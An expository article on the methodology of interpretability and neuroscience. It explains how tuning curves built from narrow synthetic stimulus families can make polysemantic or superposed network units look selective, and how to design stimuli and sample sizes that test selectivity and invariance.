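# How narrow synthetic stimulus sets can make polysemantic units look selective, and how to test for it

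## Tuning curves and the claims made from them

A tuning curve plots how strongly a nerve cell, or one component of an artificial neural network, responds as a single property of a stimulus changes. Neuroscientists have relied on tuning curves for more than sixty years, and interpretability researchers, who study the insides of artificial networks, have adopted them. A smooth curve with one peak is not enough to show that a component detects only vertical lines, say, or faces in profile. The curve covers only the stimuli that were tested, which are usually artificial and differ in only one property, and the component may respond just as strongly to others that nobody thought to test.

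### Units and the networks that contain them

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. For an image classifier, the first list holds the brightness of every pixel in red, green and blue, and the second holds a score for each category of object. A unit is one scalar variable computed between the two. The network multiplies each of the unit's inputs by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get the unit's pre-activation. A simple function, the nonlinearity, converts the pre-activation into the activation, which later layers receive.

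In many image networks, the activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, *z*), which leaves a positive pre-activation *z* unchanged and sets a negative one to zero. Pre-activations of −0.1 and −40 both give an activation of 0, so a plot of activations cannot distinguish a stimulus with almost no effect from one that strongly suppresses the unit, but a plot of pre-activations can.

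A convolutional network applies each filter, a small grid of weights, at every position in the image. Each filter produces a channel, which is a map of units with one unit per position. For example, a filter might have positive weights down its middle column and negative weights on both sides, so that the weights sum to zero. Its weighted sum of the pixels is large where a bright vertical line crosses a dark background and close to zero on a blank wall.

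Much of the evidence about single units comes from two old convolutional networks, AlexNet and InceptionV1. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet in 2012, with five convolutional layers followed by three other layers. A team led by Google researchers built InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, in 2014, and made it much deeper. Both networks learned to classify objects from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose competition version has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories.

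### How electrophysiologists build a tuning curve

Electrophysiologists record a neuron's electrical impulses, or spikes, through a fine electrode. Suppose they want to know whether a neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process most signals from the eyes, responds to the orientation of lines. They fix the length, width, brightness and position of a bar of light, show it several times at each angle from 0 to 170 degrees in steps of 10, and count the spikes. The tuning curve is the average count plotted against the angle. The eighteen bars are a stimulus family, a set of inputs generated by varying one or a few parameters while everything else stays fixed. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, give the usual interpretation, in which a flat curve means that the neuron does not encode the parameter and a peak means that the neuron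 is selective for it.

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered orientation tuning more or less by accident. They had been showing cats light and dark spots, because spots had worked well in the retina, but the cells in the visual cortex stayed silent. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, recounts how in 1958, after several hours on a single cell, they slid a black dot into the projecting instrument and the cell fired in a long burst. It was responding to a faint moving line cast across the retina by the edge of the glass slide, not to the dot. Such a cell would have had a flat tuning curve for spot size, and an experimenter who used only spots might have concluded that it was unresponsive.

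Hubel and Wiesel (1962) gave the systematic account in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*. They classified 233 of 303 cortical cells as "simple", meaning that regions where light excites the cell lie alongside regions where light suppresses it, with straight boundaries between them. Such a cell responds strongly to a slit of light that just fills a central excitatory strip. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduces the response sharply or eliminates it, because the slit then covers less of the strip and extends into the suppressive regions on either side. The filter with the positive middle column works the same way. Campbell, Cleland and colleagues (1968), in *The angular selectivity of visual cortical cells to moving gratings*, then used moving stripes to measure the shape of the tuning curve. In every orientation-dependent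 cell, the firing rate fell linearly on either side of the preferred angle until it reached zero or a base rate.

Limited recording time kept the stimulus sets small. An anaesthetised animal can be recorded for only so long, and an electrode can lose its cell at any moment. Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of their 233 simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, partly because they did not have time to map every field completely, and they admitted that some of those cells might have shown more complex properties on further study. Time is still a constraint. *Stimulus edges induce orientation tuning in superior colliculus* describes a test with stripes drifting in 12 directions. At 13 seconds per trial and ten repeats per direction, one tuning curve took 26 minutes. The experimenters also tried six stripe widths at one drift rate and six drift rates at one stripe width. Testing every combination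 of direction, width and rate on the same schedule would have taken 15.6 hours.

That experiment used imaging in a midbrain structure, so it captured many cells at once. Modern electrodes can do this too, and *Comparison of orientation encoding across layers within single columns of primate V1* covers 661 neurons. But recording more cells at once doesn't shorten the time needed to show each stimulus. The V1 experimenters showed 36 directions at four stripe widths, which is a rather narrow range of stimuli even though it takes a long time to present.

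DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, explain why longer experiments cannot solve this problem. With ten values for each of *n* parameters, a full grid needs 10ⁿ stimuli, so experimenters vary a few parameters and don't learn how the others affect the neuron. The best stimulus on the plotted axis may be a true peak, where any change lowers the response; a point on a ridge, where one parameter matters and another makes no difference; or a saddle point, which is a maximum along the plotted parameter and a minimum along one that nobody varied. All three give the same one-dimensional curve. Such interactions between parameters occur in real neurons. *Orientation Tuning Depends on Spatial Frequency in Mouse Visual Cortex* reports that the orientation selectivity of mouse V1 cells changed with the fineness of the stripes.

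### The method in artificial networks

Tuning curves came into neural network research through comparisons with the brain. A clear early example is *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (Tripp, 2016). Tripp plotted tuning curves for units in the last three layers of AlexNet and of VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, as physiologists had done for neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late visual area involved in recognising objects. He rotated a bent-wire shape, a scooter and a human head, and resized, shifted and partly covered other images.

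Some results, such as the range of sizes to which a unit responded, matched the monkey data well, but others did not. IT neurons mostly have a single preferred view of an object, while the network units' tuning curves typically had several peaks. Tripp plotted curves for the scooter because the wire shape was unlike anything in the networks' training data, but the scooter curves were also mostly broad, with many peaks.

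Artificial networks do not have the recording constraints that pushed Hubel and Wiesel towards a few slits of light. Anyone with the weights can read every unit's response to any input, the same image gives the same value each time, and running a million photographs takes modest computing power. Researchers who characterise a unit from a few dozen synthetic images therefore do so by choice or habit.

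Synthetic images are still worth keeping because they can separate features that occur together in nature. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, point out that experimenters often draw stimuli from unnatural distributions for this purpose. In photographs, for example, vertical lines tend to appear with buildings and tree trunks, but an experimenter can show a bar on a plain field. The problem is therefore relying on the tuning curve alone. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who set out neuroscience methods for use on artificial networks, likewise note that the activity profile of single neurons is often not enough to understand how a system computes.

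### Terms for what a unit does

A *feature* is a recognisable property of the input, such as an edge or a dog's ear. *Selectivity* is a stronger response to some inputs than to others within a stated set. If a smoke alarm goes off for burning toast but not for a boiling kettle, it is selective between those two, but we still don't know whether it responds to candles.

*Specificity* is the degree to which only the named feature drives the unit. *Sensitivity* is the degree to which the unit responds whenever the feature is present. A unit can have either without the other. A smoke alarm lacks specificity if shower steam sets it off, and it lacks sensitivity if it stays silent while a mattress smoulders.

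*Invariance* is an unchanged response, or an unchanged preference among stimuli, when some other property varies. A kitchen scale that shows 500 grams wherever the flour sits on the plate has an invariant response. Someone who drinks less of everything in the evening but still prefers tea to coffee has an invariant preference. The two are easy to confuse. When Tripp showed AlexNet units the same shapes at three sizes, many units kept roughly the same ranking of the shapes, though the strength of their responses changed. He called this invariance of preference "size invariance", following the usage for IT.

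A *polysemantic unit* responds strongly to several apparently unrelated features. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. An *off-manifold input* is unlike the inputs from which the network learned, such as a white bar on a black field shown to a network trained only on photographs. The network will still respond to the bar, but that response is a poor guide to how it handles photographs.

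Fields use these terms differently, and *sensitivity* causes the most confusion. Pohl and colleagues define the sensitivity of a response *r* to a feature *s* as *I*(*s*;*r*)/*H*(*s*), and its specificity as *I*(*s*;*r*)/*H*(*r*). Here *H* is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits, and *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. They warn against confusing this sensitivity with the share of positive cases that a test detects, which is what people usually mean when they call a smoke alarm sensitive.

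A small calculation shows the gap and how much the choice of stimuli matters. Suppose a unit is either on or off. An experimenter shows it 50 vertical bars and 50 horizontal ones, and it turns on for every vertical bar and no horizontal one. Both of Pohl's measures equal 1. The experimenter then adds 100 photographs that contain no vertical bar, and 25 of them turn the unit on. The unit still detects every vertical bar, so its sensitivity in the everyday sense is perfect. But *H*(*s*) is now 0.81 bits, *H*(*r*) is 0.95 and the mutual information is only 0.47, so Pohl's sensitivity falls to 0.58 and specificity to 0.49, even though the unit itself has not changed.

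### Five claims that one curve seems to support

Suppose a unit in AlexNet has a tidy orientation curve that peaks at 90 degrees, and someone calls it a vertical-line detector. That label can carry up to five separate claims:

1. *Preference*: within the stimulus family, the unit responds most strongly at a particular value, *v*.
2. *Specificity*: nothing except the named feature drives the unit.
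3. *Sensitivity*: the unit responds whenever the feature is present.
4. *Invariance*: the preference for *v* survives changes in other properties.
5. *Use*: the network relies on the unit's value as information about that feature.

Pohl and colleagues divide the evidence for representation in the brain along similar lines, with "functionality" as their word for use.

Let *f*(*x*) be the unit's response to an image *x*, and let *x*(*v*, *c*) be an image of a bar at orientation *v*, where *c* specifies the bar's width, brightness, position and background. The curve consists of *f*(*x*(*v*, *c*)) for eighteen values of *v* and only one value of *c*. The preference claim is about those eighteen responses, and we can check it by finding the largest. Because the orientations are 10 degrees apart, this gives only a rough estimate of the preferred angle.

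Specificity depends on the values of *f* for all other images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so eighteen bars are a tiny fraction of the possible images. Two units could respond identically to every bar while one of them also responded to dogs' snouts, and testing with bars alone would not reveal the difference. Adding a few other objects that fail to drive the unit helps less than it seems to, because specificity inferred this way rests on a null finding, as Pohl and colleagues caution for the brain's face area.

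A tuning curve can overstate a unit's sensitivity because the feature comes in many forms and the synthetic stimulus family contains only one. In photographs, a vertical line may be a door frame, a lamp post or the edge of a shadow. If the family shows only bright lines on a dark ground, a unit that needs that contrast will give a perfect curve but miss every dark line on a bright ground.

A tuning curve measured at a fixed *c* can't show invariance, because invariance depends on what happens when *c* changes. Physiologists have had to test for it one property at a time. In the V1 work that Pohl and colleagues review, changing the contrast changes the height of the orientation tuning curve but not its width or the preferred orientation. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) gives V1 as its example of a representation of orientation that is not invariant to where the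 bar appears. Holding *c* fixed can also hide a mistake about what a neuron represents. Pohl and colleagues imagine a search for neurons that represent the ripeness of apples, in which every ripe apple is red. A neuron that responds to redness would pass this test, but including ripe green apples could expose the mistake.

A tuning curve doesn't show whether the network uses a unit, because that depends on what later layers do with the unit's value. If all of the unit's outgoing weights were set to zero, its tuning curve would stay the same, but nothing downstream could depend on it. Evidence of use has to come from changing the unit and observing the output. The standard example in the brain is a 1990 experiment by Salzman, Britten and Newsome, which Pohl and colleagues cite. They electrically stimulated neurons with a known preferred direction of motion, and the monkeys' reports shifted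 towards that direction. The experimenters could predict the direction of any shift from the neurons' tuning, but not whether a shift would occur.

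## What a clean tuning curve can hide

Testing a unit with bars alone cannot reveal whether it also responds to dogs' snouts, and measuring its responses to the same bars more carefully doesn't help. We can show why in a few lines of algebra.

### What a stimulus family leaves out

Let *a*(*x*) now stand for a unit's response to an image *x*, and let *f*₁(*x*), *f*₂(*x*) and so on be the strengths of the features in that image. A simple model of a ReLU unit is

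*a*(*x*) = max(0, *w*₁*f*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*x*) + *b*),

where each weight *w* is the amount that its feature, at a strength of 1, adds to the pre-activation, and *b* is a constant.

Suppose an experimenter varies only *f*₁ and keeps every other feature at a fixed strength, *c*₂, *c*₃ and so on. All the other terms are then constant, and the unit's response on this family is

*a*(*x*) = max(0, *w*₁*f*₁(*x*) + *B*), with *B* = *b* + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ.

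On a plain background the other features are absent, so *B* is just *b*, and the tuning curve is the same whether the weight *w*₂ is 0, 0.9 or 900. If the background contains some of the other features, their weights affect *B* only through their sum, and infinitely many sets of weights give the same sum.

Any statistic on the family, such as a peak, a bandwidth or a p-value, is calculated from these responses, so two units with identical responses get identical statistics. No such statistic can therefore distinguish a pure unit, with *w*₂ to *w*ₙ all zero, from a polysemantic one. Testing every degree instead of every ten doesn't help, because it adds the same points to both curves. Switching from activations to pre-activations doesn't help either, because those match too.

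The formula is a simplification, since a real unit receives the activations of earlier units, not a list of features. It holds if each feature adds its own fixed pattern of activity to the earlier layer, in proportion to the feature's strength. That pattern is the feature's *direction*, and the weight *w* is the dot product of the direction with the unit's incoming weights. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis and report evidence that some concepts do not fit it. The conclusion about statistics does not depend on this assumption, because any two functions, linear or not, that give the same output for every stimulus in the family will get the same result on every test that uses the family.

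### A unit for curves, text and fur

Take a unit in an image network with the response

*a* = max(0, 1.0 × curve + 0.9 × text + 0.8 × fur − 0.2).

"Curve" here means a curved line in the image, such as the rim of a plate. Its strength is 1 at the unit's preferred orientation and falls off as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 15 degrees, so a curve rotated *θ* degrees from that orientation has strength exp(−*θ*²/450). The experimenter draws curves on a blank background, where text and fur are zero. For comparison, a pure unit would have the response max(0, 1.0 × curve − 0.2).

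| Input | Pure unit | Mixed unit |
|---|---|---|
| Curve at the preferred orientation | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Curve rotated by 10° | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Curve rotated by 20° | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Curve rotated by 30° | 0 | 0 |
| Curve rotated by 90° | 0 | 0 |
| Text alone | 0 | 0.70 |
| Fur alone | 0 | 0.60 |

The first five rows are the whole synthetic experiment. A common selectivity index takes the response at the preferred orientation minus the response 90 degrees away, then divides by the sum of the two. Both units score (0.8 − 0)/(0.8 + 0) = 1, the highest possible. Both units' responses fall to half their peak at about 15 degrees and reach zero at about 27.

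The index also depends on the background. If the experimenter had drawn the same curves over a patch of text, the mixed unit would have given 1.7 at the preferred orientation and 0.7 at 90 degrees, for an index of 0.42, while the pure unit would still have scored 1. The two units looked identical because the background was blank, which can seem like a neutral choice.

The difference is large in photographs. Suppose that out of 10,000 natural image patches, 100 contain a curve at the preferred orientation, 200 contain text and 500 contain fur, all at full strength and never together. All 800 push the mixed unit above 0.4, half its synthetic peak. Only 100 of them contain the curve, so a strong response correctly indicates a curve just 12.5% of the time.

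Looking at the strongest responses would not expose the problem either. The 100 patches with the highest activations all contain curves, because nothing else in this example exceeds 0.7, and text first appears at rank 101. This order depends on no patch containing both features. A patch with both the preferred curve and text would score 1.7 and rank first.

### Features that have no effect alone

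One remedy is to screen the unit by showing it one candidate feature at a time and keeping any that produces a response. This would detect text and fur, but it can miss weaker features.

If the unit in the example also has a weight of 0.15 on a brick texture, the texture alone gives a pre-activation of 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, which the ReLU sets to zero. Next to the preferred curve, the texture raises the response from 0.8 to 0.95. It also broadens the tuning curve, so the unit stops responding at about 37 degrees on brick instead of 27 on a blank background. If a second texture also has a weight of 0.15, the two together give 0.1 and activate the unit without any curve, even though each seemed irrelevant when screened alone.

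Testing every pair would catch these cases, but a thousand candidate features make 499,500 pairs. Adding each candidate to the preferred curve takes only about a thousand tests and would reveal the brick, because the curve already puts the unit above its threshold. Reading pre-activations takes even less work, since the brick alone raises the value from −0.2 for a blank image to −0.05.

Screening activations one feature at a time also misses suppression. If foliage has a weight of −0.5, foliage alone produces a pre-activation of −0.7 and an activation of zero, so it seems to have no effect. But a preferred curve among leaves produces only 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, less than half the 0.8 it produces on a blank field. With a weight of −0.8 or below, foliage would silence the unit for every curve, and the synthetic tuning curve would still peak at 0.8. Such a unit could respond only to curves and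 still miss many of the curves in a photograph of a garden.

### Why networks put several features in one unit

The weights in the example are invented, but superposition is the best-known explanation for why training would produce such a unit. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in networks small enough to understand completely, using artificial data whose features were all known in advance.

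Each input *x* was a list of *n* numbers, one per feature. Each feature had a fixed probability of being absent, with a value of zero, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network was trained to compress the list into a smaller number of hidden dimensions, *m*, and then reconstruct it. It computed *h* = *Wx* and *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where each column of *W* is the direction of one feature in the hidden space. Training minimised the squared error, with errors on some features weighted more heavily than others.

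With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a model without the ReLU kept the five most important features and discarded the rest. The model with the ReLU did the same when the features were almost always present, but as they became rarer, it began to store more than five by giving them directions that were not perpendicular to one another.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The network stores *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, then recovers *f*₁ as ReLU(*h*) and *f*₂ as ReLU(−*h*). This works perfectly when at most one feature is present. When both are present, they cancel and the network outputs zero for each, which gives an expected squared error of 2*p*². If the network instead used the dimension only for *f*₁ and always output zero for *f*₂, the expected squared error would be *p*.

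If each feature appears in 1% of inputs, sharing the dimension gives a loss of 0.0002, and dedicating it to one feature gives a loss of 0.01, fifty times as much. Sharing gives the lower loss here whenever *p* is below one half. Storing a feature reduces the loss every time the feature appears, while sharing adds loss only when two features appear together, which becomes rare much faster than the features themselves do. This advantage depends on the ReLU, because the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

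Crowding more features together produces *interference*, in which one feature's readout picks up others. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues put five features into two dimensions, and the network arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. If every direction has length 1, the readout of the first feature is

*x*₁′ = max(0, *f*₁ + 0.31*f*₂ − 0.81*f*₃ − 0.81*f*₄ + 0.31*f*₅ + *b*).

This is the formula for *a*(*x*) again, with weights that come from the angles between the directions. The task was only to reproduce *f*₁, so the other four terms are side effects of having too few dimensions. Training made *b* slightly negative, which cuts off small positive interference, and lengthened the directions to compensate.

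With *b* = −0.35, feature 1 presented alone at full strength gives a response of 0.65 and each of the others gives zero, so the unit would look pure in a one-feature screen. But adding feature 2 raises the response to feature 1 from 0.65 to 0.96, as the brick did, and adding feature 3 reduces it to zero, as foliage could. In the pentagon experiment, each feature was present 5% of the time. If the features occur independently, feature 1 appears with at least one of the other four in 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of its appearances, and a one-feature screen includes none of those combinations.

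Narrow stimulus sets are especially likely to miss interference because networks seem to put it between features that rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks often gave perpendicular directions to certain features that tended to occur together, and overlapping directions to features that rarely did. A researcher whose stimuli contain only features from one co-occurring group may therefore see no superposition. Elhage and colleagues considered using this to understand a network one narrow set of inputs at a time, but doubted that the resulting accounts would hold for the full range of inputs. The same doubt applies to a family of curves on a blank background, which is an extremely narrow set of inputs.

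So far the hidden layer has had no ReLU. Its axes can therefore be rotated without changing the output, and its individual units have no special status. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU there, features lined up with units. Many units represented only one feature each when features were common, and more became polysemantic when features were rarer. The same network could contain both single-feature and polysemantic units.

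They then trained networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 hidden units. Many units had a large weight for one "primary" feature and smaller weights for "secondary" ones. Such a unit's strongest activations would come almost entirely from its primary feature, while its weaker activations would come from a mixture of features. The unit that responds to curves, text and fur shows the same pattern.

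Treating a unit's weaker responses as noise can be a mistake, as one pattern in those networks shows. Some units had incoming weights like 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, with outgoing weights of ½ to A's output and 2 to B's. When B is −1, the unit's activation is only 0.5, but the outgoing weight doubles it to give the correct absolute value of 1. The large response to A is more troublesome, because when A is 1, the activation is 2, which sends a false signal of 4 to B's output. The network used another unit to suppress that false signal.

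Other weak connections probably do nothing useful. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained two toy networks from different random starting points, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The connections needed for the task were clearly positive in both networks, but the unwanted connections in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated toy network, needed and unwanted weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not have separated them. Olah and colleagues describe the note as very preliminary. On this evidence, the size of the brick's 0.15 weight would not show whether the network needs it.

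### Polysemantic units without superposition

Polysemanticity describes how one unit responds, while superposition describes how a whole layer stores features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls the two related but not the same.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that a layer with more features than units must have some polysemantic units. It gives the hypothetical example of a layer with 100 units and 200 features, where each unit represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. A researcher who tested this layer only on Python would see 100 units that each appear selective for a single feature.

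Units can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues count a representation as superposition only if the feature directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Suppose two units with no nonlinearity store two features, with values 0.71*f*₁ + 0.71*f*₂ and 0.71*f*₂ − 0.71*f*₁. Both units respond to both features, so they would look polysemantic in a plot of their responses. But the feature directions are perpendicular to each other, just rotated 45 degrees from the unit axes. Subtracting the second value from the first and multiplying by 0.71 therefore recovers *f*₁ with no interference from *f*₂.

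Lecomte and colleagues' *What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows that units can also become polysemantic by chance, even when a network has enough units to give every feature its own. The random weights at the start of training sometimes favour the same unit for two features, and training then strengthens the overlap. Both noise and regularisation, which penalises large weights or activations, can cause this.

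A unit may also appear polysemantic only because the researcher has sorted its inputs into the wrong categories. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises this problem for language models, where a unit that seems to respond to several concepts may be responding to one word with several meanings. For example, a unit that fires for river banks and savings banks may just be detecting the word "bank".

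The curve and text example has the same weakness, because many letters contain curves. A unit that fires for a street sign may be responding to text or just to the curve in a letter such as C. A sign that reads LIFE in plain capitals would help distinguish these cases, since it contains text but no curved strokes.

Deciding when features count as unrelated is difficult. According to *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), a unit is definitely polysemantic if it combines features that are statistically independent and do not interact in the process that generates the data. Researchers can meet these conditions in a toy model, but with photographs they have to judge whether they have overlooked a connection between two features.

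Finding that a curve unit also responds to fur doesn't show why it does. The network may have run out of dimensions, started with unlucky weights, or stored its features at an angle to its units. As of September 2026, according to Shi and colleagues, nobody had measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

### Three problems behind the same curve

A clean synthetic tuning curve can mislead because of unrelated inputs, off-manifold behaviour or superposed features, and the remedies are different.

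The problem in the table above comes from unrelated inputs. The unit has weights for text and fur, but the stimulus family contains neither, so the curve doesn't show how the unit responds to them. More varied inputs can reveal these responses, even if the researcher knows nothing about the rest of the layer. A few counterexamples are enough to refute a claim of specificity.

A unit's responses to off-manifold stimuli can mislead even if the unit is pure. A white arc on a black field might give a curve strength of 1.0, much higher than the low-contrast edges in photographs produce. If natural curves never exceed 0.15, the pure unit max(0, curve − 0.2) peaks at 0.8 on the synthetic arcs but never responds to a natural curve. The tuning curve is accurate for white arcs, but it would be a mistake to apply it to photographs.

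Unfamiliar images can also break the assumption that only one feature varies. Earlier layers might represent a white arc on black much like a printed letter C, with the similarity fading as the arc rotates. A text detector with the response max(0, 0.9 × text − 0.2) would then peak at one orientation and fall off on both sides, producing a clean orientation tuning curve even though it has no weight for curves.

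When features are superposed, a unit's activation remains ambiguous even after someone has listed everything that drives the unit. An activation of 0.7 from the mixed unit could come from text alone or from a curve about 7 degrees from the preferred orientation. If the network has kept the information that distinguishes the two, it is in other units.

Suppose a second unit responds as max(0, 0.9 × text + 0.8 × fur − 0.2). A later layer can subtract its activation from that of the mixed unit. The result is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 for text alone, 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for fur alone, and 0.8 for the preferred curve. The network can therefore detect curves reliably without having a single unit that does so. Calling the mixed unit a curve detector would be wrong, but its responses to text and fur don't show that the network confuses them with curves. These two units cannot separate text from fur, because both features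 drive them in the same proportions. Recovering all three features would take at least one more unit with a different mixture, which is why methods such as sparse autoencoders look for features in the joint activity of many units.

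## Designing synthetic stimuli that can refute selectivity or invariance

If two units respond identically to a stimulus family, no analysis of those responses can separate them, so the stimuli must change. A useful set includes images for which the proposed label and its most plausible alternatives predict different responses. A dispute over units that seem to respond to the number of objects in an image shows that such a set is hard to build and that the result can depend heavily on the number of images.

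### A claim and what would refute it

Some neurons in the monkey brain fire most when the animal sees a particular number of items, such as four, and progressively less for smaller and larger numbers. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, looked for similar units in a convolutional network trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. They claimed that its last convolutional layer contained units for abstract number, meaning the number of items regardless of their appearance.

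Two kinds of result could refute the claim that a unit is selective for number and invariant to the size, spacing and shape of the items. The unit isn't selective if its response stays the same as the number changes, or changes only because something else, such as the total area of the items, changes too. It isn't invariant if the size, spacing or shape of the items alters its response while the number stays fixed. It helps to write these outcomes down before making any images, because testing for each one requires particular comparisons.

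Nasr and colleagues used sixteen numbers (1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30) in three stimulus sets. In the standard set, every dot had a radius of about 7 pixels. In the first control set, the dots had a total area of 1,200 pixels and an average spacing of 90 to 100 pixels, whatever their number. The second control set mixed circles, rectangles, ellipses and triangles, and for numbers above four the items always filled a pentagon of the same circumference. They used seven images for each combination of number and set, or 336 in all, in line with the sample sizes of monkey experiments.

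They then ran a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) on each unit, with number and stimulus set as factors. An ANOVA compares the differences between group averages with the scatter inside each group. A unit counted as number-selective if number had a significant effect (*p* < 0.01) while the stimulus set and the interaction did not. A significant interaction would mean that the effect of number differed between the sets.

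In this layer, 3,601 of the 37,632 units (9.6%) passed. Their preferred numbers covered the whole range, but unevenly, with 1,110 units preferring one item and only 19 preferring 22. The average tuning curves fell gradually on either side of the preferred number and were more symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, like those of monkey neurons.

### Properties that change with number

The control sets are necessary because the number of dots can't change without changing their radius or their total area. The total area of *n* dots of radius *r* is *n*π*r*². With the radius fixed at 7 pixels, the total area grows from 154 pixels for one dot to 4,618 for thirty. With the total area fixed at 1,200 pixels, the radius shrinks from 19.5 pixels to 3.6 over the same range.

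A unit that responds only to total area would have a rising curve in the standard set and a flat one in the first control set. A unit that responds only to small dots would have a flat curve in the standard set and a rising one in the control set. Both units would show an interaction, so the ANOVA can reject them.

Total edge length is harder to rule out as an explanation. It rises with number from 44 to 1,319 pixels in the standard set and from 123 to 673 in the first control set, so a unit that adds up edges would seem to respond to number in both. The interaction test can detect the difference between the two slopes, but only if that difference is large enough compared with the scatter between images.

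A *rival family* deals with this more directly. It shares the suspect property with the target stimuli but lacks the property in the label. For example, a strip 3.6 pixels wide and 333 pixels long has about the same area and edge length as thirty dots in the first control set, though it must zigzag to fit in the image. A unit that prefers thirty objects should respond to this strip as it does to one object. If it responds as strongly as it does to thirty dots, then even with a clean original curve, the label is wrong.

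Another test of selectivity for number could join some of the dots with thin lines, which reduces the number of separate objects and adds very little area. For a unit that supposedly detects curves, a natural alternative to test is an angle with the same orientation and extent. Each family of stimuli tests only the alternative explanation it was designed for.

### Crossing one property with another

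Each of the first two sets of dots ties size to number by a fixed rule. Suppose a unit's response to *n* dots of radius *r* is *α* ln *n* + *β* ln *r*, where *α* is the effect of number and *β* the effect of radius. In the standard set *r* is constant, so the slope against ln *n* is *α*. In the first control set *r* shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the slope is *α* − *β*/2. A unit with *α* = 0 and *β* = −1 doesn't respond to number, but its slope in the control set would be 0.5.

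A *crossed design* shows every number of dots at every dot radius, so the experimenter can compare different numbers at the same dot size, or different dot sizes at the same number. Five numbers and five radii give 25 combinations. The design also shows whether the effect of number depends on dot size, which the formula above assumes it does not. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) extended this approach in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*. They gave people and deep networks the same number-comparison task, using a stimulus space that let them measure how much non-numerical features contributed.

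Crossing a few properties is feasible in an artificial network, since 25 combinations with 100 images each make only 2,500 images. Crossing every property is still impractical, so it makes sense to cross the ones that a rival explanation depends on.

### How many images the test needs

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that Nasr and colleagues had used too few images for the number of units they screened. They repeated the test with 5 to 100 images per combination of number and stimulus set. The share of number-selective units fell to about 2% with 20 images and to zero with 80. They concluded that the object-recognition network had no number sense.

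False positives on the number test probably explain only some of the number-selective units that Nasr and colleagues found. Each unit gets its own ANOVA, so the ratio of units to images doesn't in itself determine how many would pass by chance. If neither number nor stimulus set affected any unit, about 1% would still show a significant effect of number, and nearly all of those would pass the other two tests. That is about 370 units, a tenth as many as they found. Chance could explain more of them if the responses violate the assumptions of ANOVA, as ReLU activations with many zeros may do.

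The rule is weaker on invariance. Nasr and colleagues counted a non-significant effect of stimulus set as no effect, but a small sample can easily miss a real one. Suppose a unit's average response is a tenth of a standard deviation lower in one control set than in the standard set, and a tenth higher in the other, where the standard deviation is measured across images with the same number and set. The middle column below gives the approximate chance that the ANOVA finds no significant effect of set.

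| Images per combination | Chance of missing the shift | Units that passed as number-selective |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 63% | about 2% |
| 80 | 2% | 0% |

A unit unaffected by the stimulus set would pass both invariance tests about 98% of the time with any number of images. The fall to zero is therefore good evidence that no unit was strictly invariant to the changes between sets. A larger sample makes a real effect of number easier to detect, so the fall is poor evidence that the units were insensitive to number. Because the published percentages combine all three conditions, they don't show which one the units failed.

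A better rule would set a margin in advance. For instance, the experimenter could allow the stimulus set to change a unit's response by at most 10% of the range of responses that number produces, and accept invariance only if the whole confidence interval falls inside that margin. A small sample would then leave the question open instead of counting as evidence of invariance.

As a positive control, Zhang and Wu also trained the same architecture on 9,600 dot images to name the number of items, and it was 95.6% accurate on new images of the same kind. In that network, 68.4% of the units passed the ANOVA, and about 60% still passed with 100 images per combination, so units can pass the test even with a large sample. But when Zhang and Wu increased the variation in object size by 50%, accuracy fell to 64.2% and no units were selective at 100 images per combination, so the units' invariance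 had held only over the range of sizes in training.

Kajić and Nematzadeh (2023), in *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar limit in the behaviour of vision models. Even the strongest models they examined failed to discriminate quantities when test conditions differed from training conditions.

Sample size affects other measures of selectivity differently. *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons* (2016) measured selectivity by kurtosis, which is high when a unit responds strongly to a few images and weakly to the rest. As the image set grew from 100 to 50,000, the average kurtosis of units in VGG rose or stayed level. A larger set is more likely to include the rare images that strongly activate a unit. Selectivity scores from image sets of different sizes are therefore hard to compare.

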